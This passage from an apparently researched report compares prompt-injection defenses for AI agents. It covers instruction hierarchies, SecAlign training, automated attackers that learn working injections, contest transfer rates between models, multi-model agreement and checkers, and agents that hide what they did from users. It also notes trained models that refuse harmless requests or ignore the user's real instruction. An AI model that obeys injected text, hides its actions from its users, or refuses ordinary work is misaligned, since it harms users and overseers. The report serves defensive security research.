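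Wallace and colleagues gave one of the first detailed methods. They ranked text by source, from highest to lowest, as the operator's system message, the user's messages, the model's own output, and tool output. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it fits the higher-ranked ones. For example, a car salesman bot should agree if a customer asks it to speak Spanish, but not if the customer asks it to become a gardening assistant.

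For conflicts of this kind, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give the answer a model would have given without seeing the lower-ranked instruction. For indirect injection, they treated every instruction in a search result as a conflict. They trained a second model to plant instructions in search results, rewarding it when it misled the original model, and then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as though those instructions weren't there.

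Resistance to attempts to extract the system message improved by 63%, and resistance to jailbreaks improved by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also became more likely to refuse or ignore harmless requests. Wallace and colleagues point out that a model could defeat injections by never following lower-ranked instructions, but it would then be much less useful.

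Developers have since made different choices about the ranking. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), OpenAI's published rules give tool output no authority by default, while Anthropic describes a related ranking that it says is not strict. A model with a strict ranking might well fail on different texts than a model that weighs the context. However, neither policy is evidence of what the training achieved, and Anthropic's models have had lower hijacking rates under the less strict policy.

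Such a ranking does not by itself prevent hijacking. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, learned an instruction hierarchy during its original training. In tests by He and colleagues, an automated search that could rewrite an injection up to 248 times per task still hijacked the model on 37 of 40 tasks. How a developer trains the ranking, and against which attacks, seems to matter more than whether it uses one.

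### SecAlign and its result in the IPI Arena

SecAlign's preference training shows the model a good answer and a bad answer to the same input. Suppose the user wants a recipe, and the data contains the name of a dish followed by an unrelated question about yoga. The good answer is the recipe and the bad one is about yoga. Training then minimises

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(π(good) / π₀(good)) − ln(π(bad) / π₀(bad))])

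Here π is the probability that the model gives an answer, and π₀ is that probability before training. The function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. With β = 1, the loss starts at ln 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the good answer and halves that of the bad one, the bracket equals ln 4 and the loss falls to 0.22.

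The original version shows that a training recipe can create a new weakness. It always placed the injected instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the last instruction was often the user's real request, and a version of Llama 3.3 70B that Chen and colleagues trained this way completed only 15.5% of ordinary tasks. A version trained with about half of the injections at the start of the data completed 84.5%.

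The corrected method, which also uses the model's own answers, produced Meta's SecAlign 70B. In the agent benchmark AgentDojo, injections succeeded against it 1.9% of the time, compared with 14.7% for Llama 3.3 70B without the training. In InjecAgent, another agent benchmark, the rates were 0.5% and 53.8%. But the training examples contained only simple, fixed injections. In a separate test, an attack that used the model's internals to search for an effective string still succeeded 47.1% of the time. Chen and colleagues state that the model remains vulnerable to strong attackers.

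Contestants in the IPI Arena confirmed this. The organisers stored at most nine attacks per model and scenario, so the 217 stored for SecAlign must come from at least 25 of the 33 scenarios that didn't require images. That is 73% of the maximum possible for SecAlign. The share is 71% for Kimi K2 and 75% for Qwen3 VL, which have no comparable reputation for resisting injections. It is 44% for GPT-5 and 12% for Claude Opus 4.5.

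The contest didn't include Llama 3.3 70B without SecAlign training, so we can't tell how much the training helped. Llama had the highest ASR in the earlier ART challenge, so SecAlign may have started with a very vulnerable model. Still, the result suggests, as the LLMail-Inject replays did, that human attackers soon get past defenses trained on a few simple patterns.

### Training against working attacks

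Commercial developers now train on attacks that have succeeded against their own models. In December 2025, OpenAI announced a new version of its Atlas browser agent that it had trained this way after discovering a new class of injections. CyberScoop, a security news site, reported that OpenAI had built an automated attacker from language models and trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for attacks that worked. Tech Digest reported that OpenAI expects prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

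This kind of training could make models less alike. An attacker that practises on one company's agent finds that agent's weaknesses, which the company then repairs. Two developers using the same method would repair different weaknesses, unless their attackers tend to find the same ones.

How well the method works depends on the attacks. In a November 2026 study, He and colleagues compared two published automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith. They ran each against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks, kept every injection that worked, and retrained the model on the collection. PISmith hijacked the agent in 69% of the practice tasks and collected 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer hijacked it in 33% and collected 4,282.

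The researchers then tested each retrained agent on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, using three attacks that weren't in its training data, and reported the highest of the three success rates. The agent trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack, with a success rate of 47.5% compared with 27.5% for the other agent. They repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, and with a simpler training method in which the model copies its own behaviour from runs without an attack. The table also includes a third attacker, PIPETTE, which the researchers designed to look for new techniques.

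| | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injections collected on Qwen3-4B | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Tasks hijacked after reinforcement learning (of 40) | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Tasks hijacked after copying (of 40) | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Injections collected on Llama 3.1 8B | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
| Tasks hijacked after reinforcement learning (of 40) | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Tasks hijacked after copying (of 40) | 6 | 8 | 2 |

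PISmith's collection gave the worse result in three of the four comparisons, but two of those differences were only one and two tasks. Its collection for Llama was also only 7% larger than RL-Hammer's. The claim that more attacks made the agent easier to hijack therefore rests mainly on the third difference, 19 tasks against 11, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two agents were equally vulnerable. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* reports that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected Qwen3-4B. The rates are therefore much higher than they would be on a typical task.

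He et al. suspect that PISmith found a few techniques that worked and reused them on more tasks. A reward for successful attacks encourages this. Both older attackers have a rule meant to encourage variety, but it measures differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their attacker could satisfy the rule by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

To measure how varied the techniques were, the researchers had a language model describe how each injection redirected the agent. They reduced these descriptions to a list of recurring techniques, and another language model rated from 0 to 1 how well the list explained unseen attacks. RL-Hammer's score stayed near 0.20 on Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's stopped improving early. PIPETTE, which earned an extra reward for successful techniques not yet on its list, reached about 0.60.

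PIPETTE collected the most injections and produced the most robust agent in all four comparisons, so a large collection isn't harmful in itself. Variety explains PIPETTE's advantage better than it explains the gap between PISmith and RL-Hammer, since neither of their lists covered the unseen attacks well. He and colleagues don't claim that low variety is the only cause, and they haven't checked their automated ratings against human judgment.

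Other studies from the same month also found that automated attackers tend to produce similar attacks. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), the average distance between attacks written for the same goal fell by 35 to 40% over training in each of three runs. This distance measures wording, which He and colleagues consider a poor guide to technique. *AutoPI* (2026) sorted successful injections by technique and found that those from three existing attackers mostly used a few techniques. Two of the three attackers covered only one or two of the six classes of technique.

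For commercial models, it is unclear whether different companies' attackers settle on the same few techniques. If they do, the companies will fix the same weaknesses and leave the same ones open, so attacks that use other techniques should transfer well between their models. If the attackers settle on different techniques, the models' weaknesses will become less alike.

### Would sharing attacks make models more alike?

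Contest data could help developers with this problem, because people think of techniques that an automated attacker misses. But if developers learn from the same data, their models might end up with the same remaining weaknesses.

Suppose ten techniques work on both of two hypothetical models, A and B. Each developer finds six of them and makes its model fully resistant to those six, leaving four that still work on it. If the two searches are independent, an average of 1.6 techniques (4 × 4 / 10) still work on both models. If the developers instead share what they found, both models become resistant to 8.4 techniques on average, and the remaining 1.6 still work on both.

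| | Techniques that beat A | Techniques that beat both | Transfer rate from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer searches alone | 4 | 1.6 | 40% |
| Both search and pool the results | 1.6 | 1.6 | 100% |
| Both rely on the same six techniques | 4 | 4 | 100% |

Pooling makes both models more robust but also more alike, since any technique that still works on one also works on the other. The number of techniques that work on both does not increase. The harmful case is in the last row, where both developers rely on the same data and stop searching on their own. In practice, retraining seldom makes a model fully resistant to a technique, so the differences would be smaller.

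Gray Swan's arrangement for the IPI Arena is closer to the first row. Partner companies receive the attacks on their own models and on the open-weight models, so the attacks they have in common are the 957 (of 2,679 stored) on Kimi K2, Qwen3 VL, SecAlign and DeepSeek V3.1. Attacks on weaker models are probably the least useful for improving the most resistant models, because they almost never succeed against them. CAISI receives all the attacks and says it will use them to advise on future contests and improve its own measurements.

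The contest data also contain some of the repetition that He and colleagues warn about, including one contestant's 63 attacks from a single template. A developer that trained on every successful attack without sorting them by technique would devote much of its training to a few people's favourite methods.

OpenAI and Anthropic both worked on the 2025 contest, but taking part doesn't seem to have made their models equally robust so far. On Gray Swan's 2026 benchmark, Claude Opus 5 did clearly better than Opus 4.8, while GPT-5.6 Sol did hardly better than GPT-5.5. These scores don't show whether the two companies' models now fail on more of the same attacks. Gray Swan could find out by calculating the pair terms for each new contest round and checking whether they rise between companies that receive the data but not between companies that don't.

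## Does using models from several developers protect a system?

A company can build an AI agent with models from several developers, hoping that a prompt injection that hijacks one will fail on another. Whether this helps depends on how the models are arranged, because in some systems an attacker must beat every model, while in others beating any one is enough.

An email assistant could combine two models, A and B, in several ways. With routing, software sends each request to one of them, perhaps the cheaper one for easy tasks. With fallback, B takes over when A refuses or is unavailable. Under an agreement rule, the assistant acts only if both models propose the same action. With checking, A does the work and B reviews each action before it happens. Diversity can also arise without anyone planning it, because if different companies buy different models, one poisoned web page will reach agents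 that run on many models.

| Arrangement | What the attacker needs | Chance that one attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | To beat the model that gets the request | Average of P(A fails) and P(B fails), weighted by traffic |
| Fallback after a refusal | To beat A, or make A refuse and then beat B | Up to P(A or B fails) |
| Agreement | To beat both models with one text | P(A and B fail) |
| Checking | To hijack A and get the action past B | P(A fails) × P(B approves, given that A fails) |
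| Different models across an economy | To beat the models that many companies use | Average of the failure rates, weighted by market share |

Routing and fallback can make a system less safe than its best model. The IPI Arena measured attack success rates of 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If those rates applied to the same texts, a system that split its traffic evenly between the two would fail 4.5% of the time, nine times as often as Opus alone. Fallback could be worse. If Opus refused whenever it resisted an attack, and the software then gave the same text to Gemini, the system would fail slightly more often than Gemini alone. Fallback would happen less often in practice, because a model often ignores an injection and finishes the task, but an attacker who knows about the fallback could try to provoke a refusal.

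### What the assumption of independence hides

Agreement is the arrangement that most clearly uses one model to make up for another's failures. Its failure rate is

P(A and B fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails given that A fails)

If the models failed independently, the second factor would be B's own failure rate. For Opus and Gemini, the product would be 0.5% × 8.5%, or about one successful attempt in 2,350. No model in the contest had a higher ASR than Gemini, so under independence, adding any second model from the contest would mean an attacker needed at least about 12 times as many attempts.

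The IPI Arena's transfer matrix gives an estimate, without assuming independence, of how often an attack that beats one model also beats another. Attacks that beat Opus also beat each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. At those rates, one attempt in 250 to 450 would beat both Opus and a second model, compared with one in 200 for Opus alone, so the attacker would need only 1.2 to 2.3 times as many attempts.

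The same reasoning applies to other rows of the matrix, shown in the next table. An agreement rule stops the attacks that beat the first model but not the second.

| Attacks that beat | Second model | Also beat the second model | Removed by requiring agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Any other | 44–81% | 19–56% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1–5% | 95–99% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 | Any other except Opus | More than 10% | Less than 90% |
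| Qwen3 VL 235B | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 0% | About 100% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% | 99% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | One of the more vulnerable models | 25–64% | 36–75% |

The fair comparison is between a pair of models and its stronger member alone, so the rows with the highest numbers on the right are misleading as evidence for diversity. Adding Opus to Qwen stops nearly every attack that beats Qwen, but so would replacing Qwen with Opus. For any pair that includes Opus, the relevant row is the first, where requiring both models to agree stops between a fifth and just over half of the attacks that beat Opus. An attacker who knew that the system required agreement would also practise on Opus, because a text that beats Opus is already likely to beat the other model.

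These figures assume that both models read the same text in the same scenario and that each attack gets one try. The 44 attacks on Opus are a small sample, and contestants' reuse of attacks may have inflated the overlap. The contest's concealment rule makes the overlap too low for a system that compares only the proposed actions, because such a system would also let through attacks that the second model obeyed but revealed. Nobody in the contest tried to beat two models at once, and an attacker who could test texts against the actual pair would probably do better than one who practised on Opus alone.

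Agreement between models is also a weaker check against injection than against ordinary mistakes. Two models that misread a difficult email may well make different mistakes, and the system will detect the disagreement. But if both obey the same injected instructions, they will usually propose the same action.

Requiring two models to agree causes problems even when nobody is attacking. If each model completes 90% of ordinary tasks, both complete between 80% and 90% of them, and the system cannot complete the rest. An attacker who only wants to block an action, such as a payment, needs to mislead only one model. The builder therefore has to decide what the system does when the models disagree. For an email assistant, the obvious choice is to ask the user, but users who get many such requests may start approving them without reading.

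### The same question in ordinary software

Engineers debated this question about ordinary software decades ago. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. The method depends on the programs failing on different inputs.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the best-known test of that assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They did not discuss the task with each other, and each program had to pass 200 test cases before it was accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs.

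Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But several programs failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed together. Knight and Leveson had suspected this beforehand, because people who solve a hard problem separately tend to make mistakes in the same places.

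Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had misdescribed it. The dispute is partly about what the result implies. It shows that engineers can't assume that programs fail independently, but a second program can still help if the failures overlap only partly.

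A recent repeat of the experiment supports both sides. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents built on 23 models and had them write programs in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 test cases. On a million new inputs, at least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. In the most common mistake, agents tested whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size by using the circle that passes through all three, which isn't always the smallest one that contains them. Agents from different vendors made this mistake in all three languages.

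Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for groups of three. Most programs gained less than these averages suggest, because one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the single-program average. Without it, that average would be about 173. Voting works well against mistakes that only one program makes but poorly against those that many share. The worst group of three still failed 419 times.

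The counts of failure-free groups lead to the same conclusion. Ron and colleagues report that 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs never failed. But 27 of the 48 programs were perfect on their own, so 10,296 groups had a perfect majority and couldn't fail. The other 7,000 groups had at least two flawed programs, and voting hid all the flaws in only 1,548 of them (22%). In the rest, at least two programs failed on the same input.

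A test like this needs many failures to analyse, and very reliable systems rarely fail. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical software requires. Robust AI models raise the same problem on a smaller scale. If Opus (0.5%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%) failed independently, both would fail in one attempt in 20,000. Observing ten such failures would take about 200,000 attempts, and contestants made about 12,000 on Opus. A vendor that advertises two models as independent safeguards therefore probably can't have tested that claim directly.

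The aircraft and railway systems that Knight and Leveson describe also had a safe response to disagreement, which AI agents often lack. The Airbus A310 ran two programs to control parts of its wings. It disconnected the system if their outputs differed by more than a set amount, because backup procedures allowed the crew to fly and land without it. A Swedish railway system turned signals red when its two programs disagreed. The equivalent for an agent is to take no action and ask the user, which suits a bank transfer better than a task the user delegated to avoid thinking about it.

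### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Models from different developers have more in common than two groups of students do. For example, the models learn from much of the same web text. Since 2025, several studies have measured how much the models' ordinary errors overlap.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another leaderboard, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

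| Leaderboard | Agreement expected from guessing | Observed agreement | Increase if both models come from the same developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm (71 models) | 33% | 60% | 2 points |
| Hugging Face (349 models) | 13% | 42% | 7 points |

The last column adjusts for differences in accuracy and, on Hugging Face, for some other similarities between the models. Using a model from a second developer removes only a small part of the agreement. More accurate models also agreed more often when they were wrong, even when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) used a different measure of similarity and also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

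Models from different developers can also be closely related. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that having different developers is weak evidence that models are independent, because developers train on overlapping text, sometimes build on the same base models, and test against the same benchmarks.

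The effect of the overlap depends on how a system combines the answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but the vote often went to a popular wrong answer. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

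The 98.4% figure supports agreement rules more than voting. If a system answered only when all 15 models agreed, it would be wrong on at most 1.6% of the questions, though it would leave a great many unanswered. But the questions in a legal exam don't adapt to the models, whereas an attacker looks for the few inputs on which every model is wrong and can try again after each failure.

One way to express the overlap is to ask how many independent models would give as much information as a correlated group. For n models whose answers have an average correlation ρ,

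effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) used five models to decide which software packages involve cryptography. Their answers had a correlation of about 0.52, so the five were equivalent to about 1.6 independent models (5 / 3.08). Part of that correlation comes from packages that are easy to classify, on which all the models should agree, so it is a poor estimate of how often they make mistakes together.

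For code, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured the loss more directly. They had 12 models solve 224 programming problems and calculated

redundancy effectiveness = (reliability with voting − average reliability alone) / (reliability if independent − average reliability alone)

A score of 1 means that voting improves reliability as much as it would if the programs failed independently, and 0 means that it adds nothing. Groups of three programs scored 0.43 and groups of five scored 0.44. With five, average reliability rose from 0.88 to 0.91. Groups built from a single model scored below 0.3, so mixing models helped. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt's wording.

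None of these studies involved an attacker, so they don't measure how often two agents will follow the same injection. But they show that models from different developers often fail together even without an attack, and that mixing developers recovers some of the lost protection.

### Can one model check another?

When one model checks another's actions, the important design choice is what the checker reads. In the example of the email that makes an assistant archive the dentist's note, a checker that reads the whole inbox also reads the attacker's text, which could manipulate both models. The transfer matrix then gives a rough idea of the risk, though approving an action is a different task from carrying it out.

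If the checker receives only the user's request and the proposed action, the attacker can influence it only through the details of that action. The checker can flag an attempt to archive an email when the user asked only for a summary. But it can't detect a wrong action that seems reasonable given the request. If the user had asked the assistant to tidy the inbox, archiving the dentist's note would seem to be part of that task.

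A checker may also be too lenient towards a model that resembles it. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether other models' answers to difficult questions were correct, without giving them the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that tended to make the same mistakes as the judge. After controlling for each model's accuracy, the correlations between this similarity and the scores were still between 0.35 and 0.65. In one example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B judged that a much smaller Qwen model was right 71% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate.

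Kim and colleagues also found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer, because a judge will accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. This is a good reason to use a checker from a different developer than the agent's. But models from different developers can still make the same mistakes, and this evidence concerns exam answers. A checker that gives too much weight to official-sounding text might approve an action for the same reason that the agent proposed it, but neither study tested that.

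The contests provide little evidence about using one model to check another. LLMail-Inject's defences included a language-model judge, but the contest didn't compare judges from different developers. A useful experiment would replay the stored IPI attacks on an agent with a checker, varying whether the checker can read the attacker's text and whether it comes from the agent's developer or another one.

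### One attack, many companies

Economists and computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kim and colleagues cite Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), who showed how this can harm employers, and Bommasani and others (2022), who wrote about applicants whom every employer rejects because all the employers use the same system. Bommasani and colleagues also proposed that systems with shared components would produce similar outcomes.

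Kim and colleagues tested the concern in a simulation with real résumés and job descriptions, in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of its applicants. If 20 firms had ranked the applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used one of 20 language models, picked at random, about 20% got none. Part of that gap is legitimate, since weak candidates should do badly everywhere, but it means that having a choice of models doesn't make firms' decisions independent. However, Kim and colleagues also cite Peng and Garg's argument that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because those who get offers have more employers to choose from.

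An injection planted on a popular web page is a similar case, because many agents read the same text and the damage depends on how many follow it. If every company used Claude Opus 4.5, the attacks that contestants found against it would hijack at least half of the agents, judging by its rerun rate. With a mixture of the contest's models, the same attacks would hijack 44 to 81% of the agents built on each of the other models, so switching to a mixture would hardly limit the damage from a strong attack.

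The mixture would also expose more agents to weak attacks. An attack found on Qwen3 VL would fail on almost every agent running on Opus but succeed on many running on weaker models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns of correlated failures across different AI systems, and using several vendors doesn't remove that risk. But if everyone used the most robust model, a newly discovered technique that worked only on that model would expose every agent at once. The contest data can't be used to estimate how likely that is, because it contains only attacks that people had already found.

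The weakest model matters even more for jailbreaks, because the attacker chooses which model to use. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the nonprofit FAR.AI in July 2026, compares the cost of finding a jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or hacking. An attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every field tested cost $58 to develop. FAR.AI found no such attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one would cost more than $14,000. It concludes that security depends largely on the weakest models people can reach, because anyone refused by one model can switch to another.

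That reasoning applies less strictly to injection. The victim chooses the model, and the attacker may not know which one it is. An attacker with no particular target can still plant a text that works on weak models and wait for users of those models to read it. For an individual company, the robustness of its own model therefore matters more than the variety of models elsewhere.

### When diversity does help

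The case for mixing models is strongest when they are about equally robust but have different weaknesses. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that if models made independent errors, the best team would be the most accurate models. This no longer holds when errors overlap. In one example, a group from several model families with an average accuracy of 72% answers a question correctly, while a group with an average of 81% gets it wrong because nearly all its GPT models make the same mistake.

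In a security example, Jain and colleagues found opposite weaknesses in Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus failed in 30 of 60 battles over the secret and in none of the 60 over the forged review scores, while Gemini failed in 3 over the secret and 26 over the scores. Each model failed in about a quarter of its battles overall. A system that failed only when both models did would fail in at most 3 of 120 battles, or 2.5%, because in each scenario the two can't both fail more often than the stronger one does.

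That bound doesn't depend on independence, so it is more reliable than the product of the two rates. But these two scenarios are extreme, so the gain would be smaller over a typical mixture of tasks. The attackers also faced one model at a time. If developers know which model is better at each task, they could do just as well by sending each task to that model, which requires running one model instead of two. The pair is most useful when nobody knows in advance where each model is weak.

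The contests offer modest evidence of differences between model families, since even the largest group of near-identical attacks in the IPI Arena covers only 9 of the 13 models.

The most interesting transfer rates in the matrix are those between the Claude, GPT and Grok models that were neither the strongest nor the weakest. Attacks that beat GPT-5 also succeeded against Sonnet 4.5 more than 10% of the time, but the organisers give no exact rate. An agreement rule for those two models would remove 85% of the attacks that beat GPT-5 if the rate was 15%, but only half if it was 50%. A company deciding whether to pay for two comparable models needs that rate far more than the 44 to 81% for Opus.

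### Limits that don't depend on the model

The organisers of both contests drew a different lesson from the transfer results. Dziemian and colleagues argue that better training can't be the only defence and call for limits in the system around the model, such as restricting what an agent can do and keeping untrusted content away from the part of the system that decides what happens next. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also calls for additional defences.

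A restriction is an ordinary rule in software. An email assistant that only needs to write summaries can have permission to read messages and no permission to archive or send them. The chance of harm then becomes

P(harm) = P(model is hijacked) × P(the rule allows the action, given that the model is hijacked)

This has the same form as the formula for two models, but the second factor doesn't depend on the wording of the injection. A program that checks whether the assistant has permission to archive messages doesn't read the email, so an injection that works on every model in the contest would have no better chance of passing the check than a clumsy one.

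With isolation, the system plans its steps before it reads any untrusted text. One part chooses the steps from the user's request alone, and another reads the untrusted text and returns only what a step needs, such as a date or a sender's name. An instruction hidden in an email may mislead the part that reads it, but that part has no tools and can't add a step to the plan.

The IPI Arena's scenarios show where such limits fail. The organisers chose harmful actions that belonged to the agent's normal job, such as marking an important email as read during a sorting task or inserting a security hole into code the agent was asked to fix. An agent can't fix code without permission to edit it, so a rule about permissions can't block the second attack. Isolation has trouble with it too, because the edit depends on what the agent reads in the code. Isolation also prevents some useful work. For example,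 a user who asks an assistant to "do what my manager's email says" wants it to follow instructions in what it reads.

An injected instruction can still mislead the user if the isolated part of the system writes the inbox summary. It can make the summary leave out the dentist's note, even though no part of the system can archive anything. This does less damage than a payment to a stranger, but the limits on the system's actions don't prevent it.

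Neither contest tested limits of this kind, so the organisers' recommendation is an inference from how models failed without them. The inference is reasonable and doesn't depend much on the exact transfer rates. Dziemian and colleagues point out that an agent may process thousands of outside texts a day, so even a low success rate matters if enough of those texts are attacks. Limiting what a hijacked agent can do is useful whether or not the same attack would have hijacked other developers' models.

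Some limits would also address concealment, which made many of the contest's attacks dangerous. Dziemian and colleagues note that an agent's log of actions is too long and complex for users to check in practice. Software could instead take the important actions, such as payments, deletions and sent messages, directly from the log and show them to the user in a short list. A hijacked model could still write a misleading reply, but it couldn't remove an item from that list.
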